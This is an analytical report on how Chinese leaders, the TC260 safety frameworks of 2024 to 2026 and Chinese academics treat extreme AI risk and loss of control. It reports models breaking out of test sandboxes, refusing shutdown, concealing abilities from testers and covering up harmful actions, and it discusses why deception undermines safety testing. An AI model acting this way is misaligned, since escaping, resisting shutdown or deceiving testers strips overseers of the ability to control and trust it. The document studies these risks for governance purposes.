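The arms control white paper of November 27, 2025 has a clearer origin, because the State Council's information office issued it. It describes the risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses as "increasingly prominent". In *AI Safety in China #24*, Concordia AI says it believes no earlier policy document directly from the central government had highlighted this danger. This warning added to the official account of extreme risk, since the leaders' earlier statements had hardly mentioned AI-aided weapons of mass destruction.

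The addition was also narrow, since the white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention dangers from AI. Concordia AI suggests that the white paper may single out chemicals to draw attention to a workshop that China had just co-hosted with the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. On military AI, the white paper calls for people to keep control of weapon systems, which China had already called for in its 2022 position on autonomous weapons.

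### Xi's speech in Shanghai

In January 2026, Xi warned about loss of control at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. As far as outsiders know, he first applied the term to AI specifically in a speech at WAIC in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies makes this point in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of analysts' comments on the conference. She adds that Xi had previously made his fullest remarks on AI in closed Politburo sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. The Shanghai speech was public, and its audience included foreign governments as well as Chinese officials.

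Safety was the second of Xi's four main points in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026), after open development and before respect for different civilizations and better global governance. He called on countries to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and to put in place laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". He also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security too far.

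Xi mentioned loss of control only near the end of the speech, in part of one sentence. He said that because AI is advancing so fast, the world must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The wording implies that such measures already exist, but he did not describe any.

Almost all of the safety language had a history:

| Xi's wording in July 2026 | Earlier Chinese use |
|---|---|
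| AI that is "secure and controllable" | 2017 national plan; 2019 governance principles |
| AI "always under human control" | 2021 ethical norms; 2023 Initiative; Premier Li Qiang, July 2025 |
| Early warning and emergency response | Zhang Jun, July 2023 (in similar words); Politburo session, April 2025 |
| Preventing "abuses and malicious use" | 2023 Initiative |
| "Inherent and secondary risks" | Categories in Framework 2.0, September 2025 |
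| Measures to "forestall loss of control" | A principle in Framework 2.0 |

The entry on loss of control matters most. The principle in Framework 2.0 reads "trusted application, preventing loss of control" in The Straits Times' translation, and Xi's speech likewise referred to loss of control and called for AI to be a "trusted tool". An expert commentary on the CAC's website had explained the principle as a defense against risks to human survival, including a scenario of AI "breaking loose". If Xi's speechwriters borrowed the phrase, they took it from a document that clearly used it for an extreme risk, and it passed from non-binding guidance to the country's top leader in ten months.

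Arcesati is more cautious. "Controllable" has several meanings in Chinese AI policy, and she finds it unclear whether the leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match human intentions. The strongest hint she finds that they do is the word "inherent", which might refer to flaws in the models' design.

Official commentary since the speech gives that hint little support. Two days later Xinhua published *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) ("Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Safety and Controllability"), which cites technology ethics, data security and regulatory systems as examples of inherent and secondary risks. The reporters also discussed biased algorithms, information bubbles and invasions of privacy, but gave half a sentence to the possibility that AI could get out of control and harm human welfare.

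In a December 1 *People's Daily* article, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Accelerate the Building of a Safe and Controllable AI Development System"), Zhang Hongshi (2026) counts hallucinations, data abuse and deepfakes among the inherent and application risks. He lists "system loss of control" as a source of secondary risks to public safety, which also suggests that the term doesn't refer to a problem in model design. Zhang heads the academy of social sciences in Guangxi, a southern region, and doesn't speak for Xi, but his article is a fair sample of how lower-level officials have understood the speech.

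Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought the placement of the topic mattered more than the vocabulary. Leaders used to mention AI safety in passing or at the end of their remarks. Xi made it one of his four points, a few days after discussing it at some length at a national science and technology conference. Lu links the change to the progress of Chinese models, which are now close enough to the frontier that their safety is a practical matter. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another consultancy, expected stricter rules and more pre-release testing to follow.

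The firm commitments in the speech were about access to AI. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centers with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also described AI as a fine steed (千里马) that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Zhang Jun had feared that AI might bolt like a horse. Xi instead presented it as a valuable horse that needed a good rider, and he treated control as a condition of speed, as Ding had in his comparison with brakes.

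In August 2026 the *People's Daily* published an article by Meng Fanzhe (2026) about an actual case. *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Riding the Fine Steed of AI Well") describes OpenAI models that "lost control" (失控) during an internal security test. The models broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of a platform for open-source AI without being told to. This use of 失控 is close to what specialists mean by loss of control.

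Meng concluded that governance had not kept up with the technology and that open models make people safer. Safeguards in several closed models had prevented the platform's engineers from analyzing the attack, so they used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. This somewhat supports the claim that open models help defenders, but it doesn't show that open models are less likely to escape. The Straits Times reports that in the same month, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a British government institute's testing sandbox.

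### The Qiushi article on human survival

*Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theory journal, published a much graver warning on November 16, 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of "breaking away from human constraints". Qing Yuan adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that do not match human expectations, and that there might even be "major safety risks that threaten human survival".

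Qing Yuan states the first claim as a present fact (已有) and the other two as possibilities (有可能, 甚至可能). The article cites no incident or study for the first claim, although the OpenAI case is an obvious candidate. Still, the sentence names an extreme risk more plainly than any of the leaders' statements since 2023 had, in words that could not describe hacking or forbidden speech.

The warning takes up one sentence in an article of several thousand characters. Qing Yuan describes four challenges for global governance:

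1. AI keeps improving itself, so regulators are aiming at a moving target.
2. Its risks cross borders and make one another worse.
3. The gap between rich and developing countries is growing.
4. Countries have different values, which makes common rules hard to write.

Qing Yuan raises the threat to survival at the end of the second challenge, after discussing faked recordings of politicians, criminals using AI to attack water and power systems in several cities, and military systems whose errors could quickly escalate a conflict. The sentence on survival opens with "even more alarming" (更令人警惕的是), so Qing Yuan ranks this threat above everything else in the paragraph, even though it comes last.

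The rest of the article focuses on other issues. One full paragraph covers the development gap, citing World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI startups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Another, on values, contrasts a Western emphasis on individual rights with developing countries' concern for fair development. Neither paragraph mentions AI escaping human control, nor does the section on the weaknesses of existing governance.

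The proposed remedies are modest for a danger of this size. Qing Yuan repeats Xi's July sentence about monitoring, early warning, emergency response and human control almost word for word, and calls on countries to develop and share tools for detecting risks and tracing software flaws. Because rival blocs are unlikely to reach full consensus soon, the article recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and services for ordinary people. That could build trust, but it would delay work on the gravest danger.

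Qing Yuan also says that "individual countries", evidently the United States, have used export controls and exclusive clubs that held back cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. Joint risk assessment would be especially relevant to loss of control, but it is not on the list of subjects to start with.

On November 27, *Qiushi*'s website published three extracts from the article. One, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"), reprints the four challenges almost unchanged, so it is not an independent warning. The sentence on survival is more prominent there because the remedies are on a separate page, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Jointly Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System").

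Publication in *Qiushi* gives the warning considerable political weight because the journal exists to explain the Party's thinking, but it does not make the warning a decision of the Central Committee. The article gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan. According to DigiChina, another *Qiushi* essay, published the day before Xi's speech in July, seemed to favor a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgment and power in an age of AI.

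These ideas had circulated for years. In 2021 the Peking University team wrote about a catastrophic intelligence explosion, in 2025 Framework 2.0 referred to human survival, and in September 2026 Framework 3.0 warned about AI that improves itself faster than people can control. It was new for a central Party journal to combine these ideas and add that the first signs of escape had already appeared.

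### The state security minister's list

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had set out a very different order of dangers two months earlier, in an article for a CAC magazine. In Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, a translation of its opening, Chen describes AI as an arena of "strategic rivalry among major powers". He then lists six risks, which appear in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's Minister of State Security: AI Development Brings Six Major Risks and Challenges"), a repost by the financial site JRJ:

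1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumors and stir up conflict.
2. **Cyberattacks.** AI finds software flaws and builds attacks faster and more cheaply.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and Chinese users feed sensitive information into foreign products.
4. **Technological monopoly.** Some countries restrict others' access to advanced technology in the name of national security.
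5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms can worsen prejudice, and automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility.
6. **Warfare.** Algorithms increasingly shape intelligence, targeting and decisions in battle.

The list does not include loss of control. Chen comes closest under espionage, where he mentions open-source agents, popularly known as "lobsters". These agents have access to a user's device, and a human intruder could take over that access remotely.

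In the second item, Chen cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which attacks are fully automatic and AI fights AI. He writes that some countries and organizations can now find flaws in bulk, combine them into an attack path and complete complex hacking tasks. He sees a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. In his scenario the models do what the attackers want, whereas Meng and Qing Yuan were concerned about models that act against human wishes. Chen does not discuss casualties, but a successful attack on a power grid or water supply could kill many people, so the risks he describes may well include catastrophic ones.

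The Straits Times cited Chen's warning, along with Xi's speech and the Frameworks, in a report on China's preparations for AI escaping human control. Chen's warning does not support that connection, because loss of control is not among the six risks he listed. Those risks match the duties of his ministry, which protects the Party's rule and hunts foreign spies, so the omission is weak evidence about how seriously Chen or other leaders take loss of control.

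Chen's remedies are more concrete than Qing Yuan's. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants stronger security reviews, closer coordination among departments, faster legislation on AI research and use, and more work on Chinese chips and software. He also proposes a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. Xi had called for monitoring and early warning to keep AI under human control, but most of the threats Chen lists come from foreign governments, spies and hackers.

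## How did the national standards committee's risk framework change from 2024 to 2026?

On September 14, 2026, the day after Chen Yixin's article appeared, TC260 published the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Chen had warned about people using AI to attack China. The new edition includes a danger he did not list: an AI agent with a legitimate task might attack a computer system without anyone asking it to.

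TC260 has published an edition of its framework every September since 2024. Because the committee and subject stay the same, the three editions come closest to a controlled comparison of how the official account of AI risk has changed. In 2024, loss of control was the last of 26 risks and was treated only as a future problem. By 2026, the drafters also treated it as a problem in existing models. Most of the listed risks are still ordinary ones, however, and the framework is not binding. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("News 1+1: AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!"), the interviewer introduced the third edition as guidance rather than compulsory law.

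### Who writes it, and how it sorts risks

The CAC guides the drafting, and TC260 releases each edition during China's annual cybersecurity week, but the institutions that organize the work have varied. According to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the national computer emergency response center brought together AI specialists, research institutes and companies to write the 2025 edition. For the 2026 edition, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released") instead named the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support center. Some differences between the two editions may therefore reflect the change in drafters rather than a change in concerns about AI.

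The wider group includes companies with a stake in the outcome. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments of the 2025 edition, along with research labs, universities and technical bodies close to the government. A warning that remains after such a process is probably not just one official's private concern, although the companies may have had a chance to soften it.

The drafters now sort risks into three classes:

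- **Inherent risks** come from weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. A chatbot that invents a court case is an example.
- **Application risks** arise when people use AI carelessly or maliciously, as when a fraudster imitates a relative's voice.
- **Derivative risks** are AI's wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, such as falling demand for labor.

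The English contents page of the 2026 edition translates the Chinese word for the third class (衍生) as "derivative" in one heading and "secondary" in another. The English text of Xi's July speech also translates it as "secondary".

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) had only the first two classes of risk. It put AI's effects on society, along with loss of control, under the "ethical risks" of applying AI. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* also dates the third class, derivative risks, to 2025, although Geopolitechs describes it as already part of the 2024 edition.

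### From seizing control to a sudden leap

The last entry in the 2024 list is "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". Its single sentence warns that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". According to The Straits Times, TC260's 2024 edition was the first time China explicitly described such a scenario, although the Peking University team had written about machines escaping human control in 2021.

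The entry follows one on discrimination and another on changing views of employment, fertility and education, though the drafters did not say the list was ranked. The heading is more informative than the order, because the drafters put the scenario under ethics rather than in the long section on the technical flaws of models.

The 2025 edition kept the scenario almost intact but added a trigger, sudden "leaps" in intelligence that go beyond expectations. In Jiang's (2025) translation, in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, AI might then acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. The drafters were probably no less confident in 2025 than in 2024, although English versions can make the later edition look more hesitant. Jiang's translation uses "cannot be excluded", whereas the official 2024 English uses "there is a risk", but The Straits Times reports that the 2024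 text had the same qualification as the 2025 one.

The trigger matters because the framework relies on "agile governance", in which officials follow the technology closely and adjust their measures as it changes. That can work if AI improves gradually. If its abilities jumped, officials might discover the danger too late to adjust.

The drafters also moved the loss-of-control scenario to the derivative risks and added two other passages on the subject. One was a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which Xi later echoed. The other was an appendix on trustworthy AI, which addresses human control first. Sheehan and Singer report that the appendix recommends a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the "final decision-making authority".

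Expert commentaries, at least one of them on the CAC's website, presented these additions as a major change. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote that the core objective had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. According to Jiang, Wang called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance and counted humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework should protect. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology also tied the new principle to human survival. In Sheehan and Singer's translation, Hong credited the framework with bringing "existential risks" into policy and gave AI-aided weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI as examples.

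These commentaries are the best evidence that the drafters meant the principle to cover extreme risks, since the CAC is unlikely to have published Wang's if it badly misrepresented the text. But they are the views of individual scholars, and they overstate the shift. The 2025 edition gives more attention to extreme risk, but it is also more detailed about almost everything else, with new or expanded passages on job losses, the electricity and water that data centers consume, emotional dependence on chatbots, and the loss of independent learning.

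### Misbehavior in existing models

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) introduces a concern about recursive self-improvement, the process behind the "intelligence explosion" in the Peking University paper. It says that AI has already shown (已显现出) signs of accelerating its own progress in this way. It leaves open whether the speed and direction of that progress will exceed what people can foresee and control, and says the question calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕).

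The concern about losing control over AI's development comes at the end of a paragraph, after automated cyberattacks and the spread of digital risks into the physical world. It opens with a phrase meaning "looking further ahead", so the drafters do not present this loss of control as imminent. But the 2025 scenario depended on a leap that might come someday, while in 2026 the drafters thought the process that could produce such a leap had begun.

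A more concrete addition to the inherent risks is "behavior deviating from expectations" (行为偏离预期). The framework warns that a model trying to complete a task may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorization, and get around safety protections. It may also deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A box below the entry gives examples, which the drafters attribute to industry reports. Some models have refused to shut down when a user told them to. Others have recognized that they were in a test and concealed their abilities or actions to get a better result. Some have also broken out of an isolated test environment into outside systems. The drafters conclude that such behavior could defeat safety limits and human intervention, and that it raises new doubts about whether people can control and interrupt AI systems.

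The box limits its claim to "individual models" (个别模型) and names no model, developer or study, so readers cannot tell whether any of the models were Chinese. The third example resembles a known OpenAI case that Meng Fanzhe had described in the *People's Daily* a month earlier. The examples are therefore believable, but they show what Chinese drafters had read about and accepted rather than what Chinese laboratories had found.

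The explanation for the behavior also changed. In 2024 and 2025, the drafters included self-awareness in the chain of events leading to a struggle for control, much as the Peking University authors had in 2021. In the 2026 entry, a model does not need to be self-aware; it breaks the rules because doing so helps it finish its task. This is much closer to how most safety researchers now describe the problem.

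The drafters' decision to list this behavior as an inherent risk supports the same reading. It treats the behavior as a flaw in the model rather than as misuse or a remote effect on society. Rebecca Arcesati had wondered whether "inherent" in Xi's July speech referred to flaws in model design. TC260's text from two months later lists models that act against human wishes among the inherent risks. That cannot show what Xi meant, but it makes the interpretation more plausible than the official commentaries on his speech did.

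In introducing the three classes, the 2026 edition still lists among the derivative risks the older, larger fear that AI might escape human control. Loss of control therefore appears twice, once for what might eventually happen to humanity and once for what models already do. The edition doesn't explain how the second might lead to the first.

Agents account for much of the change. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News that large models had moved since late 2025 from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that what agents do online can now affect the physical world. The 2026 edition has separate entries for agents and for embodied AI, such as robots, and its principle on loss of control now mentions the behavior of agents. In the Chinese text, an appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine of the 48 pages, compared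 with two for the appendix on trustworthy AI, which contains the general principles.

Much of this material concerns familiar engineering problems. The four risks listed for agents are abuse of identities and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. Many involve an outside attacker or a careless setup. An agent that misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong files is out of control only in the loose sense of *shikong*.

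### Weapons and cyberattacks

The framework covered AI-aided weapons from its first edition in 2024, which included them under the misuse of "dual-use" items, meaning goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill "non-experts" need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The warning also covered cyber weapons that find and exploit flaws automatically.

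In 2025 the drafters explained how this might happen. In a passage quoted by Jiang, they wrote that developers often train models on broad collections of text that may contain basic knowledge about such weapons, and that some systems can also retrieve outside documents to use in their answers. Extremists or terrorists could exploit these capabilities, which would undermine existing controls on weapons and threaten peace "across all regions". Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern model inevitably involves dual-use knowledge.

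The framework's countermeasures changed less than its description of the risks. Sheehan and Singer cite excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training as one of the 2025 countermeasures, but the 2024 edition already contained that measure in nearly identical words. It also called for tracing the end use of AI systems to prevent their use in making weapons of mass destruction. Excluding data from training addresses only part of the danger described in 2025, because a model may still be able to retrieve dangerous documents that it never saw in training.

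The treatment of cyberattacks changed more, with less focus on human attackers. The 2024 edition describes people who use AI to find flaws, write malicious code or send fraudulent emails. The 2026 edition has a separate heading for AI's effects on cybersecurity, with three entries. The first covers attackers who can now launch complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and the second covers defenses that rely on fixed rules and can't keep up.

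The third entry describes an agent that goes beyond its rules while pursuing a legitimate goal, forms the intention to attack and carries out the attack by itself. TC260 says that in a serious case this could cause large-scale cybersecurity incidents without warning. This is the framework's clearest case of a risk crossing from misuse to loss of control. In a second box, TC260 reports that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks. It attributes this to weak limits on behavior, poor isolation and inadequate monitoring, all of which developers can address.

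### Whether the remedies fit

The measures against loss of control have multiplied over the three editions:

| Edition | Wording | Placement | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI may acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control | Last of 26 risks, under the "ethical risks" of applications | Emergency management for AI in key sectors |
| 2.0 (2025) | The same scenario, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Derivative risks; also a general principle and the start of an appendix | Final human say at critical stages; circuit breakers and one-click control |
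| 3.0 (2026) | Models may take permissions and resources without authorization, deceive testers and refuse instructions; self-improvement may outrun human control | Inherent risks, with a box of examples; also the preface, a general principle and derivative risks | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response; repeated testing; a risk-management appendix for agents |

The 2024 framework's remedy for uncontrollable AI hardly suited the danger. A table at the end lists technical measures for every risk, and the only one for uncontrollable AI is "emergency management and control measures" for systems in government, critical infrastructure, and fields that affect public safety and health. A system that copied itself and gathered resources would not necessarily stay within those sectors. The table prescribes the same measure for AI's effects on the traditional social order.

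TC260 made a more promising proposal in the 2024 edition's general governance measures. AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold" would have to be registered and have safety protections from design to maintenance. This rule would single out frontier models, but the drafters gave no figure for the threshold and applied the same requirement to any system used in certain industries.

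In 2025 the drafters proposed measures specifically for stopping an AI system. Sheehan and Singer list circuit breakers, which would cut a system off automatically, and "one-click control" for "extreme situations". These would help with a system that malfunctions, or one that follows instructions until it goes wrong. They would be much less useful against a system that resists being stopped, and a year later the drafters reported that some models had resisted.

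Sheehan and Singer regard the 2025 edition as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, including the ease with which criminals could train "malicious models". That edition proposed only to strengthen assessments of how flaws spread from these models to products built on them. The 2026 edition adds that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that its developer cannot repair every copy. A developer's one-click control would not reach the copies either. The drafters also criticize closed models, because their makers design the safeguards themselves and do not let outsiders check them.

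Testing is central to the newest approach. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses on These Areas"), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, described a system in which companies would assess their own models, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. The tests would change as the technology developed.

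Models that behave differently under test are a problem for this plan. If a model can recognize an assessment and conceal what it can do, it might pass all three layers. TC260 acknowledges that this new behavior casts doubt on the validity of safety evaluations, a problem the Peking University team had warned about in 2021. More varied tests should make concealment harder, but neither Li's remarks nor the box explains how an inspector would know whether a model was still hiding its abilities.

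The 2026 edition calls for active research into shared norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks" from AI (灾难性风险), a term that does not appear in the English text of 2024. The call is one clause of a very long sentence in the paragraph that introduces the principles. The drafters do not define the term there, name anyone to do the research or set a date. They also do not say whose agreement would make the norms shared, although they want international consensus on governance in general.

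The first principle is also broader in the 2026 edition. In 2024, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The new version adds risks to human survival and development. This gives extreme risks the same formal standing as threats to the interests that Chinese regulators routinely protect, though it places no new burden on anyone.

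The grading system could eventually matter more than either passage, because regulators could attach their strictest requirements to its top level. SESEC reports that the 2025 edition introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on how people apply a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. But these criteria suit products better than experiments. A very capable model running only inside a laboratory would score high for intelligence but low for extent of use, even if it were the model most likely to escape.

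### What the drafters kept

Ordinary risks still dominate the list. The 2026 edition has 17 entries in the inherent class alone, and only one, "behavior deviating from expectations", describes a model that acts against human wishes. The other 16 include invented facts, biased algorithms, poorly labeled training data, inaccurate personal information and faulty chips. Counting entries is a crude measure, since one catastrophe could outweigh many small harms, but it is a fair guide to where companies that follow the framework would spend most of their time.

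Officials from the drafting bodies had similar priorities when they presented the 2026 edition on television. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support center said current governance lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Wang also said coordination was poor where AI overlaps with data security and personal information. Li talked about tests, room for innovation and help for developing countries. In the CCTV News report, neither mentioned catastrophic risk or AI escaping human control. A short report leaves out a great deal, but these were the subjects chosen for a national audience in the week of the release.

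The framework is as committed to growth as it was in 2024, when one of its principles was to "prioritize the innovative development of AI". In the 2026 edition, promoting innovation is the "first priority" (第一要务), and preventing risk is the "starting point and goal" of the work. The drafters see no conflict between the two, and they recommend regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new technology under supervision and correct their mistakes. Wen defended the combination in a television interview, excerpted in English in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). He argued that safety measures should become stricter as innovation exposes specific risks, so there is no fixed balance to find. That is sensible for risks that first appear in small accidents, but a sudden leap of the kind described in 2025 might not be preceded by any.

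Both editions also classify foreign export controls as an inherent risk. In 2024, TC260 wrote that "certain countries" might use technology barriers and export restrictions to "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain". The 2026 edition adds services to the chips, software and tools that China might lose. It puts models that deceive their testers in the same class of risk.

Listing another government's trade policy as an inherent risk does not fit the framework's own definition, which says that inherent risks come from technical defects and weaknesses. The entry makes more sense in Chinese, where *anquan* covers both the security of supplies and the safety of machines. It is still politically useful, because it allows Chinese officials to describe American chip restrictions as a threat to AI safety. The 2024 edition required companies that provide AI models abroad to comply with export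 controls, so the drafters do not object to such controls in general.

The framework is voluntary, so its influence depends on how regulators use it. In the CCTV News interview, Wen compared it to a ruler that officials can use to measure a company's conduct, and suggested that companies that followed it would earn their customers' trust. TC260 began turning parts of the earlier editions into standards within months of their release. Chinese developers can ignore the passages on loss of control without breaking any rules until regulators turn those into standards too.

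## What do Chinese academics argue about extreme risk, and where do they disagree?

Since 2023, well-known Chinese academics in computer science, law, international relations and public administration have argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They disagree about how much warning people will get, who should have the power to stop a dangerous system, and whether talk of human extinction mainly helps American companies. Nobody appears to have measured how many of their colleagues share these views.

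### Superintelligence and deceptive models

Zeng Yi, who led the drafting of the Beijing principles, warns that a superintelligence may have no motive to protect people. In a July 2023 speech to the UN Security Council, quoted by MIRI, he said that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind" and that giving it such reasons might take decades. Elsewhere he compares the gap between a superintelligence and people to the gap between people and ants. People are far cleverer than ants but rarely treat them kindly, so intelligence alone gives no reason to expect kindness. In a statement quoted by Wasil and Durgin, Zeng concludes that the biggest obstacle to coexistence lies in humans, not AI.

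The argument also has to assume that a superintelligence would pursue projects that conflict with human needs, because indifference alone would not make it set out to harm people. People seldom set out to harm ants, but they destroy nests when they build roads. Zeng has mentioned one such conflict, competition for resources, though in the interview that MIRI cites he presents it as something "many people believe".

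Zeng's remedy seems to have become stricter. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He told Shen Qiusha of the newspaper Wenhui Daily (2023) that companies were all rushing into large models but few people were discussing how to prevent the risks. He doubted that six months would be long enough, but thought it much better than no preparation. By February 2026, his advice in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) was "better slow than sorry". That April, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said that there was no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. If developers had to find such a method before continuing, they could wait indefinitely.

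Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, is more concerned about deception. In June 2025 he warned that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". Researchers at two institutes he leads had recently contributed to an experiment, described by Concordia AI, that put 12 models through 14,400 simulated decisions in situations such as wars and pandemics. Many models chose harmful actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to cover them up, and those with stronger reasoning often did so more. The result fits Yao's claim that deception grows with ability. But a model in a simulated war may be reproducing a familiar story, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

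Yao's preferred remedies appear in the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings he founded in 2023 with Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua and two foreign scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Wasil and Durgin quote the first year's proposals. Leading developers would spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Governments would define "red lines", and any system that crossed one would be terminated immediately, along with all its copies. Developers would have to convince regulators that their systems would not cross these lines, both before release and, for the most advanced models, during training.

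If Yao is right about deception, the last of these proposals faces the problem TC260 acknowledged in 2026, because a deceptive model might also pass a regulator's tests.

The group's most recent meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on human attackers. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) reports in *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* ("Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Widespread Harm to Society") that participants warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. They also warned about the spread of technology for biological misuse.

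Other leading computer scientists accept that advanced AI is dangerous but disagree with Zeng about slowing down. Huang Tiejun, a co-author of the Peking University paper, signed the same pause letter. But by mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defenses, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* He said people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. He has also called for spending as much on risk as on development, though he doubted anyone would. According to the essay, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang chairs, has not itself produced much safety research.

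Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. His laboratory is one of China's most active in safety research, so he has put resources behind the idea. But safety and capability have no common unit, so it is hard to know whether a laboratory is advancing them at the same rate.

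Zhang Bo of Tsinghua argues that people who want machines to become intelligent "cannot make them completely obey human 'control'" and must allow them some freedom and initiative. If he is right, the official demand that AI always remain under human control would limit what AI can do, which Chinese leaders have not acknowledged in their speeches.

### A legal power to stop dangerous AI

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed one of the strongest domestic remedies. In a late 2025 essay summarized by Concordia AI, he argues that China's existing AI rules are fragmented, poorly coordinated and unclear about who has authority. He also cites leading scientists' warnings that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could threaten human survival. He wants a comprehensive AI law that covers every stage from design to retirement, followed by a "safety valve"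 that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk technologies.

Zhou insists on strict trigger conditions to prevent abuse of this power. Concordia AI's summary does not list any, and they would be hard to write. If the State Council had to wait for a serious accident, it might act too late. If a general finding of "high risk" were enough, officials could use the power against a company for political or commercial reasons. A third option is to tie suspension to the results of safety tests.

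Zhang and colleagues, a team from Chinese, British and American universities, propose a way to design the tests that Zhou's essay does not supply. They want Chinese regulators to require "frontier safety policies", in which a developer states in advance how it will test a model for dangerous abilities, what result would count as a warning, and what protections would follow. They compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit the losses. The State Council could use the same warning thresholds to decide when a suspension was justified, although a developer that writes its own thresholds has an incentive to set them high.

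Zhou himself had identified that conflict of interest earlier, in *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024) ("Platform Governance of the Safety Risks of AI Foundation Models"). He gave the main role in safety to the companies that build and run large models because they can find and correct problems in their own systems, but he also listed their weaknesses, including vague ethical rules, too little computing power for tests, and a tendency to favor themselves. The two proposals are compatible, since companies could handle daily safety work while the state kept an emergency power.

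A more theoretical proposal comes from Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance"), Weng (2025) asks lawmakers to imagine an AI "Chernobyl" and plan for the worst case through measures such as safety thresholds, backup systems and greater transparency. Weng also wants to stop the present generation from passing on problems such as energy consumption and "ethical debt", so the planning covers much more than machines that escape control.

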